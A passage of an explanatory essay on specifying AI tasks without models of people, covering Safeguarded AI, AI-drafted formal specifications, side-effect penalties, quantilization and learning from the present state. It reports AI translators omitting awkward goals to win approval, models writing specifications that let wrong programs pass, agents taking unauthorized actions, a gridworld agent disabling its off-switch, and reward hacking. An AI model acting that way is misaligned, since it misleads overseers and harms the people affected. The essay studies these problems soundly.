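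The largest public effort built around this division of labor is Safeguarded AI, which has 59 million pounds from ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple (2024) set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI*. AI models would help experts build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and write safety specifications in terms of it. Teams of people would audit the models. AI would then produce proofs that a control system met the specifications, and a "gatekeeper" would allow only systems with such proofs to operate. One aim was to answer skeptics who think that nobody can define real-world safety in formal terms, and the plan was to do so with a tool that experts who are not mathematicians could use.

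ARIA has since changed the plan twice. In November 2025 it stopped selecting a dedicated machine-learning team because it expected that ordinary AI models, which were improving fast, would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway (*AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). It moved 18 million pounds from that work to tools for modeling and proof. Later it dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, citing urgency and the speed of AI progress (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page). The change also moves the program away from grids and supply chains, where requirements are hardest to state exactly, to a field where people can state many of them exactly.

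The program's current thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), argues that people should focus on specifications, because as proof becomes automatic "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions." It calls for tools that help people write specifications with AI, work out goals that are tacit or shared by several parties, and audit the result for edge cases and hidden assumptions. The program hopes to see these capabilities developed by the end of 2027, when it closes. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists a theory of specification languages among the work still under way, and the open funding is for cybersecurity.

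Ammann also recognizes in the thesis that specifications contain value judgments. One kind of specification limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. For example, if a grid has a 2 percent chance of a major blackout each year, the specification might let a new controller raise that chance by at most 0.1 percentage points. A verifier can use the model to check that the risk stays within 2.1 percent, but somebody has to decide what counts as a major blackout and why an increase of 0.1 points is acceptable. The program is funding research on how the people affected could make such choices together. One of its teams, led by the founders of the startup HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains as part of its work on modeling those supply chains.

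The plan assumes that AI can help write and check formal work without anyone having to trust it blindly. Ammann lists this as an open question for the program, because how much help people can safely take depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are.

### Drafting for approval

The translator has learned what people approve of, and a person decides whether to approve its drafts. This brings back part of the danger that Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to avoid, that an AI will produce work that only looks good.

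The translator can omit important goals without trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a company trains it on whether operators approve its drafts. A draft that includes a clause about night service in a poor district raises questions and delays the project, while a draft without the clause is approved quickly. After enough rounds, the translator will learn to avoid awkward subjects. Without the clause, the solver will cut night service whenever that improves the score. Operators can produce a similar effect without training by requesting new drafts until one reads well.

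This approach keeps some of the restriction's benefits. The solver does the most powerful search and has no information about people beyond what the specification contains, so a bug in the solver is less likely to lead to manipulation. The translator can be a weaker system whose behavior people already know. But a weaker translator leaves more out of the specification. Claude Opus 4.8 covered too little of the task in more than 40% of its specifications, so operators will have a reason to use the strongest translator they can get.

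Defenders of the arrangement reply that a specification is much easier to inspect than the work it governs. Miranda (2026) argues in *Asking the Right Question* that when a verifier checks the proof, a person has to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, which is much less to check. Miranda grants that checking a translation is not trivial and that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

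Fermat's Last Theorem fits this reply very well because its statement is one line long. Axiom Math's classification of finite simple groups is a harder case. Its statement depends on 5,600 lines of definitions, which a specialist reading at two minutes a line would need about 187 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to get through. Reading the proof would take far longer, but AI wrote the definitions as well as the proof, and the definitions determine what the theorem means.

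Miranda's reply is therefore strongest when the definitions come from a library such as Mathlib, which many people have read and used. An operator with a new engineering task rarely has such a library. A transit specification would need definitions of a journey, an accessible station and a noisy street, and the translator would write most of them. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, calls autoformalization a specification task, not just a change of notation.

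A short specification is also not necessarily a good one. The translator may have left something out, and an operator can check every clause without noticing that one is missing.

A second AI can do some of the inspection. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which one language model translates the formal text back into English without seeing the request, and another compares the translation with the request. In one test, the request was to remove the front element of a list, but the formal version described removing the last. Dafny verified it anyway, as it did all 182 defective Dafny examples. The translation described the result as every element except the last, which made the mistake obvious.

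The separation matters because a model that has just read "remove the front element" is likely to read that into the formal text. When the researchers showed the translating model the request, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 3 points. On 1,296 Lean examples, claimcheck caught 88 percent of the defective statements and accepted about 87 percent of the good ones. A single model that saw both texts, with the same guidance about harmless rewordings, caught 96 percent of the defective statements but accepted only about 70 percent of the good ones. The researchers made most of the Lean defects by mechanical edits, such as negating a statement or changing a number. A translator that had learned to leave out awkward subjects would probably be harder to catch.

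claimcheck also compares a specification only with the request. The operator's request for a transit network doesn't mention wheelchairs or cemeteries, so the tool has nothing to compare those clauses with, although such additions are a large part of the reason to use a translator. The software developer nikomatsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, suggests a way to handle decisions that no machine can check. An AI agent records the inputs that it relied on and its reasons. Software checks that the inputs are accurate and flags the decision if any of them changes, and other agents reread the reasons later, when a better model may notice a mistake. A translator could cite the accessibility law behind its door width in this way. The method gives reviewers something to dispute for each clause in the draft, but no record exists for a clause that the translator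 never considered.

### How much a solver must learn about people

Garrabrant and Rohin Shah have argued about whether AI should model people, and part of their disagreement bears on how to specify tasks without such models. Shah described the problem in terms of information. An AI system could behave in a vast number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want halves the number that remain. If a city can build or omit each of 30 stations, singling out one network takes 30 bits. A specification that leaves about a thousand networks has supplied 20 of them, and the solver settles the other 10 without regard to anyone's wishes.

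Shah argued that the most useful systems will be the ones that get the most information about what people want and interpret it correctly. A system must understand people well to have a good idea of what they want, so one that avoids modeling them has less information to work with. Shah therefore expected tools that work from formal specifications to be useful only up to a point.

Garrabrant's case rested mainly on safety. A system that models people may manipulate them. A system that people do not oversee closely may learn to reason in harmful ways, but close oversight tends to teach it about people. Garrabrant thought both risks deserved work and researchers had neglected the option of avoiding human models. Garrabrant and Shah hardly discussed usefulness in their recorded conversation, so Garrabrant did not answer the argument about bits there. Shah did favor steering AI toward work that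 needs little human modeling, such as physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing.

The translator partly answers Shah, because it can supply bits of information that the operator would have forgotten and the solver could not have guessed. But that information is still about people after the translator has written it as formulas. A specification detailed enough to pick out the network that residents want would describe the residents in some depth, and Shah noted that a human model can be implicit. The danger depends on which facts the specification contains. The solver learns what residents will tolerate from a limit on noise at night, but it learns nothing about how to mislead them. A table predicting how each neighborhood would vote on a new line could help the solver learn both, so operators have a reason to examine what a specification reveals as well as what it omits.

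### Having the intent and serving it

This arrangement depends on the translator inferring what the operator wants. But a system given the operator's intent can still produce something that passes a check without serving that intent.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three language models a written requirement and a C program from a programming contest, and asked them to write a formal specification for checking the program against the requirement. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong, but the researchers did not tell the models which. A wrong program should fail when checked against a specification that follows the requirement.

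Some of the models' specifications let wrong programs pass. Suppose a program must return the largest number in a list but always returns the first. A weak specification might require only that the result be somewhere in the list. A model misled by the program would write a specification that requires the result to equal the first number. The verifier accepts the program in both cases, although the model's instructions included the requirement in plain language. The researchers also tried a workflow in which the model first worked out the expected behavior from the requirement alone, and a second model judged the result. Neither this nor the other advanced prompting methods they tried fully solved the problem.

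The SWE-Proof experiments found a similar gap in finished work. Given only the problem report, Claude Opus 4.8 produced repairs that passed the hidden tests for 85.0 percent of the problems. Ma and colleagues then had an AI auditor look for inputs on which each repair behaved differently from the correct one, and the share of problems with a passing repair fell to 58.2 percent. Nearly a third of the repairs that had passed the tests were wrong.

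The gap remained when the researchers gave Claude a full description of the correct behavior in structured English, so a vague report doesn't fully explain it. Claude passed the tests on 97.8 percent of the problems, but its repairs also survived the audit on only 80.0 percent. For about 18 problems in every 100, its repair satisfied the tests but not the description, even though the description was in a language that Claude handles well.

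Neither experiment shows that a model recognized the right answer and chose a shortcut. Claude could not see the hidden tests, so many of its wrong repairs were probably ordinary mistakes. Whatever the cause, an operator would have received work that passed its tests but did not do what the description required.

When Claude received the description as a formal specification and had to prove that its code met it, the gap between passing the tests and meeting the specification fell to 0.9 points on average. A proof covers every input that the specification allows, so a repair that worked only on the tested cases could no longer pass. The researchers could use this check only because they already had the correct repair for each problem and had built the specification from it.

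## Ways to work with incomplete specifications

A specification for a new task will probably have gaps even if a language model helps to write it. But the argument against AI without human models succeeds only if those gaps also lead to harm that nobody prevents. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) covers two broad remedies for misspecified objectives: limiting what a system can do, and learning rewards from people. Limits suit an AI without human models, but learning what people want would give it a human model, unless people do the learning themselves and rewrite the specification.

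### Inspecting results and revising the goal

The simplest precaution is to look at a design before building it. *Thoughts on Human Models* argues that this check, which it calls an independent audit, is more useful when the system has no model of the people doing the checking.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 transit designs a system returns are good. Inspectors pass 90 percent of the good designs and 5 percent of the bad ones, so 90 good designs and 45 bad ones get through. A design that passes then has a 67 percent chance of being good. Now suppose the system has learned what inspectors approve of and shapes its designs accordingly, so that half of the bad ones pass. Then 90 good designs and 450 bad ones get through, and a design that passes has only a 17 percent chance of being good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a high score means less if the student prepared by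 studying past papers instead of the subject.

This comparison assumes that both systems return good designs equally often. If an incomplete specification means that only 1 percent of designs from the system without human models are good, a design that passes inspection has a 15 percent chance of being good, which is no better than the 17 percent for the system that models people. If the system that models people returns good designs half the time, its passing designs have a 64 percent chance of being good, even though half of its bad designs also pass. Independent inspection therefore favors leaving out human models only if operators can specify the task well enough for good designs to be reasonably common.

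Kumar and Garrabrant warn that a pass can become less reliable if planners patch the specification after each rejection, because patching removes only the flaws that inspectors can see. If planners simply requested fresh designs until one passed, that design would still have a 67 percent chance of being good, however many they had rejected. But if patching eventually allows 20 percent of bad designs to pass, and one in ten designs is still good, the chance falls to 33 percent. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure toward hidden flaws weaker than the pressure from a system that models approval, because people apply it once per round of testing, while such a system applies it throughout its search.

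Inspectors also have to know what to look for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the model also did something unauthorized, such as changing the wrong record. An inspector who checked only the goal would have passed all of these runs. The researchers could count the violations because they had written rules for each task specifying which actions the user had authorized. The violation rate was 38.8 percent on tasks with ambiguous requests and averaged 8.4 percent on the others.

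Revision can work better if people see the results as they develop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied this in the same model that produced their theorem about omitted attributes. At regular intervals, people look at the state of the world and keep the robot's objective, replace it or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because the robot could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone reacts. In the worst case, the best policy is to switch it off immediately. The guarantee needs four further conditions:

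- The robot wastes nothing, so whatever it takes from an omitted attribute goes to a listed one.
- It changes the world slowly compared with how often people step in.
- It does not interfere with people's ability to change its objective or stop it.
- At each interval, people list the attributes where a little more money, or whatever is scarce, would do the most good.

In the railway example, the city starts with 2 units of money on speed, 2 on capacity and 8 on quiet. Extra money does the most good on speed and capacity, so people list those two in the robot's objective. The robot moves money out of quiet until each attribute has 4 units. At that point an extra unit does equal good anywhere, so the division is the best possible and people stop the robot. If they had let it continue, the same incomplete objective would have ruined the city.

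The guarantee can also end before the city reaches the best division. Suppose the city adds low fares as a fourth attribute and starts with 2, 2, 2 and 6, but an objective can list only two attributes. The three attributes with 2 matter equally, so the robot might take money from the one left off the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that people can still reach the best division if the robot also holds every unlisted attribute constant. People would list the attribute that most needs money and the one that least needs it, and the robot would move money between them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that each of these requirements is hard to meet in practice.

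If a program returns only a finished design, people can't step in while it works unless operators make it stop after every small change and show them the plan. Revising the specification along the way removes the need to write a complete one in advance, but people must still notice when anything that matters starts to get worse.

### Penalizing side effects

If a robot held everything missing from the written objective constant, any gain on that objective would be a real gain, provided that the objective weighs its listed attributes correctly. But this can rule out most of the benefit. In the three-attribute railway example, a city that kept quiet fixed at 8 units could never move to the better division of 4, 4 and 4. A robot also cannot hold something constant if nobody has told it what to measure.

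Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a way around the need for a list. They reasoned that actions with bad side effects usually change an agent's ability to pursue many different goals. Breaking expensive factory equipment, for example, interferes with every goal that needs the equipment, probably including the goal its designers should have written. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some auxiliary goals and penalizes actions that change how well it could achieve them:

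`R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)`

`Penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|`

`Scale(s) = sum over i of Q_i(s, nothing)`

R(s, a) is the reward the designers wrote for taking action a in situation s. Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could earn on auxiliary goal i after taking that action, and Q_i(s, nothing) is the most it could earn after doing nothing for one step. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

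Suppose an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal, and the shortest route pushes a crate into a corner from which it can never be moved. If the agent did nothing, it could earn 10 on one auxiliary goal and 20 on another, but trapping the crate would reduce the 10 to 4. The penalty is this loss of 6 divided by a scale of 30 and multiplied by λ, so with λ at 0.67 the agent loses about 0.13 points. If each extra step reduces the reward by 0.4 percent, the agent loses less than 0.01 points by taking a route that is two steps longer and leaves the crate movable, so it chooses the longer route.

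Turner and colleagues ran this test in a gridworld, a small simulated room divided into squares. An ordinary reinforcement learner pushed the crate into the corner, while the agent with the penalty reached its goal without trapping the crate. Five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to produce this behavior, and none of them was a rule about crates. The result is encouraging for an AI without human models because nobody had to specify what counts as a side effect.

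The same paper shows that the agent's behavior depends heavily on other design choices. With λ above 1, the agent never reached the goal. Reaching it ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue the auxiliary goals, and the penalty for that outweighed the reward. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses so that the agent has no incentive to disable its off-switch. In one gridworld, an agent penalized only for losses disabled the switch.

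Designers also have to choose a baseline, the state against which they measure change. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. When the penalty compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put it back to be destroyed. Turner and colleagues avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

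Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, pointed out that this baseline also has a drawback. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, which could let the wind knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to close it. Doing nothing can also be dangerous, for instance when the system is driving a car.

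Their main objection is that a penalty on change treats harmful and harmless changes alike. In their example, an AI controls a chemical plant and earns a reward for production, minus a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction releases 1 tonne of poison and another releases 10 tonnes of oxygen, with equal production, the AI will choose the poison. Changing λ, the weight on the penalty, doesn't help, because at a low value the plant releases poison and at a high value it shuts down. The penalty has to count poison as worse than oxygen, which is the kind of value judgment that operators hoped the penalty would let them avoid.

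Designers could express such judgments through the auxiliary goals, but they would then face the original problem of writing goals that cover everything they value. The random goals worked in the gridworld because the harmful actions there also changed the agent's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's options, which are not the same as other people's. Railway noise has little effect on what a design program could achieve later, so the penalty could be close to zero even if the noise keeps residents awake.

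*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) makes it easier to choose λ. It replaces the auxiliary goals with any set of scores, such as ratings from smaller AI models, and adjusts λ after every action. People choose an acceptable rate of harm. If that rate is 5 percent, one harmful action raises λ by as much as 19 harmless actions lower it, so in the long run about one action in 20 causes harm. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the actual rates stayed close to the targets.

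People still have to choose the scores, the default action and what counts as harm. The method also learns from harm that has already happened, which is acceptable for an agent that makes thousands of small decisions but not for a city that builds one network. Kumar and Garrabrant list side-effect measures among existing safety research that doesn't need human models. But they think these measures make most sense for agents that act directly in the real world, and such agents will probably need to model people anyway.

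### Optimizing less

If strong optimization turns omissions into harm, operators can ask for a good design instead of the best one. Jessica Taylor developed a method for this called quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. Operators begin with a trusted distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. They rank the actions by the written objective and pick one at random from, say, the top 1 percent.

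The top slice holds 1 percent of the total probability, so choosing only from it makes each action there at most 100 times as likely as before. Each action does the same harm as before, so the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the harms are.

Suppose one in a million of the networks that experienced planners would draw has a hidden flaw that costs 10 billion pounds. The expected cost of using one of their networks at random is 10,000 pounds, so the expected cost of sampling from the best 1 percent is at most 100 times that, or 1 million pounds. But if the flaw raises a network's score above all the others, an optimizer will choose that network every time, at a cost of 10 billion pounds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one.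 The pick is very likely to be safe, whereas optimizing as hard as possible might mean choosing only from bad apples.

Limiting risk this way also limits how good a result operators can expect. Suppose the planners' networks save an average of 9 million hours a year, with a standard deviation of 1 million and a normal distribution. The best 1 percent save about 11.7 million on average, and only about one network in a billion would save 15 million. To get one like that, operators would have to sample from the top billionth, which would raise the limit on expected cost to 10 trillion pounds, too high to offer any protection.

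Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee as well. If a system makes two choices in a row, each from the best 1 percent, a harmful pair can become 10,000 times as likely. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm. A transit designer can avoid most of this problem by ranking whole networks instead of choosing one station at a time.

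*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilization's guarantee requires a limit on how much good the omitted considerations can add. Without that limit, the enormous unrecorded benefits of some trusted actions could hide the enormous unrecorded harm of others in the average, and the top slice might contain only the harmful ones. Even with the limit, a system that takes any action outside the trusted distribution has no guarantee.

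Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and the reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers learned from recordings of people playing, ranked by the flawed reward. They did better than the reinforcement learners on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, by copying the top 1 percent of recordings, and did slightly worse than imitation on the other two.

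Developers of language models use a relative of quantilization called best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. This makes any answer at most N times as likely as before, so picking the best of 100 has the same limit as sampling from the top 1 percent. The winning answer still tends to be one whose score is too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that picking at random, but favoring higher scores, can reduce this effect while keeping most of the gain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers an answer's score when that score is uncertain.

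These remedies have had limited success. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied softer selection to models that control robots and called it a modest mitigation. Selection that was too sharp favored overrated actions, and selection that was too soft ignored useful information. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) used a model small enough that its results could be calculated exactly. As optimization of one proxy increased, the true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then fell to 0.40, so stopping early would have helped. With a second proxy, the true reward fell from the start, so it was best not to optimize at all. An operator who sees only the proxy can't tell which case applies.

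Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect weaker optimization to be worth using as a safeguard, because it lowers performance on everything. It is more positive about short planning horizons, citing experiments in which language-model agents avoided some multi-step tricks when training rewarded each step according to an overseer's approval and ignored later outcomes. But a system trained on approval is learning a model of people.

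Quantilization can also bring in a human model, because a distribution based on how likely people are to take each action is a prediction of human behavior. Operators can avoid this by using a fixed collection of networks that planners have already drawn, which contains information about people but no general model of them. Such a collection is hard to obtain. The guarantee requires flawed examples to be rare in it, and a city has perhaps a few hundred real networks, so the top 1 percent would be two or three.

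### Learning from the present state

Some researchers have looked for the missing information in the world itself. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observed in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives. In their example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is still unbroken even though Alice has been walking around the room, which suggests that she wants it intact.

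Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would walk into it on half of their trips. After three trips, there would be a one in eight chance that it was still whole. If Alice does care, it would almost certainly be whole. A robot that started at even odds should now put the probability that Alice cares at 8 in 9. The researchers' algorithm makes this kind of calculation for many possible sets of preferences by considering every path Alice could have taken to reach the present state.

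Unlike a simple penalty for change, the method can separate changes that people mind from changes they don't. In one gridworld, a toy train circled a track. An agent penalized for any change stepped on the train and broke it, because a broken train stays where it is. The agent that reasoned about Alice left the train alone. In another gridworld, the train needed a new battery. Penalties for change discouraged the agent from using one, but the agent that reasoned about Alice saw that the train was running and a battery was missing, so it delivered the next battery.

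All of this requires a human model. The calculation assumes that Alice usually picks the better of two actions, and more reliably when the difference is large. It also makes an assumption about how long she has been acting. The result is an estimate of what Alice wants, which Kumar and Garrabrant propose to leave out.

The inference also has gaps. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, the robot learned nothing about it and broke it. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but Shah and colleagues note that the method would not discover this because people did not put it there. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extended the method to simulated robots, sometimes with a single observed state. It notes that a messy room doesn't show how clean its owner would like it, because the owner may be too busy to tidy up. Similarly, platforms may be crowded because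 a city ran out of money, not because its passengers like crowds.

Language models are now another source of such information, since people have written a great deal about vases and trains, but a language model is also a model of people. Operators who want to keep models of people out of the solver could use a cruder version of the idea. A program could list the features that all existing networks share, such as room for ambulances at level crossings, and flag any new design that lacks one. It would not need a theory of why planners included these features, but it also couldn't tell safety features from old habits, so a person would have to sort the list.

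### The four methods on a transit network

Suppose a city's objective covers travel time, deaths and cost, but its operators forgot to include night service for a poor district. The solver can then save money by cutting that service.

| Method | What happens to night service | What people still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect and revise | Inspectors restore it if one of them notices the gap | A sense of everything the city cares about, and time to look |
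| Penalize side effects | The solver keeps it if the penalty measures night travel | A baseline, a set of measures and a weight |
| Optimize less | The result probably keeps it if almost all trusted networks have it | A trusted collection of networks and a limit on departing from it |
| Learn from the present state | The solver keeps it if buses already run there at night | A model of the people who shaped the city |

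Optimizing less guarantees protection only against rare flaws. If planners neglected poor districts in 30 percent of the trusted networks, and neglect improved the score, the highest-scoring 1 percent could all neglect them. Learning from the present state would repeat the same injustice, because a district that has never had night service gives no evidence that anyone wants it.

Combining methods reduces the burden of specification. Suppose that 2 percent of the networks in a trusted collection have a serious flaw. A network chosen at random from the best 10 percent is flawed at most 20 percent of the time. If inspectors then pass 90 percent of sound networks and 5 percent of flawed ones, as before, a network that passes is at least 98 percent likely to be sound. This calculation doesn't require a list of the possible flaws, so a complete specification is not strictly necessary, but it does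 depend on a good collection and on inspectors whose judgment is independent of how the solver chose.

That works for a network much like existing ones. If the network were unlike anything built before, no trusted collection would include it, the present city would provide little information about it, and inspectors would not know its typical failures. Operators would then have to write down more of the requirements themselves, for a kind of network they have little experience with.

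Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer, instead of subtracting it from the reward as usual. This suits an AI without human models better. Without knowing what people want, a system that understood the atmosphere could have warned in 1930 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and left people to decide whether that mattered. Operators would have to judge the predicted effects, which is easier than thinking of them all in advance. But the system could not tell which of a railway's many effects people would most want to hear about, so somebody would still have to decide what it should measure and how large a change must be before it reports one.
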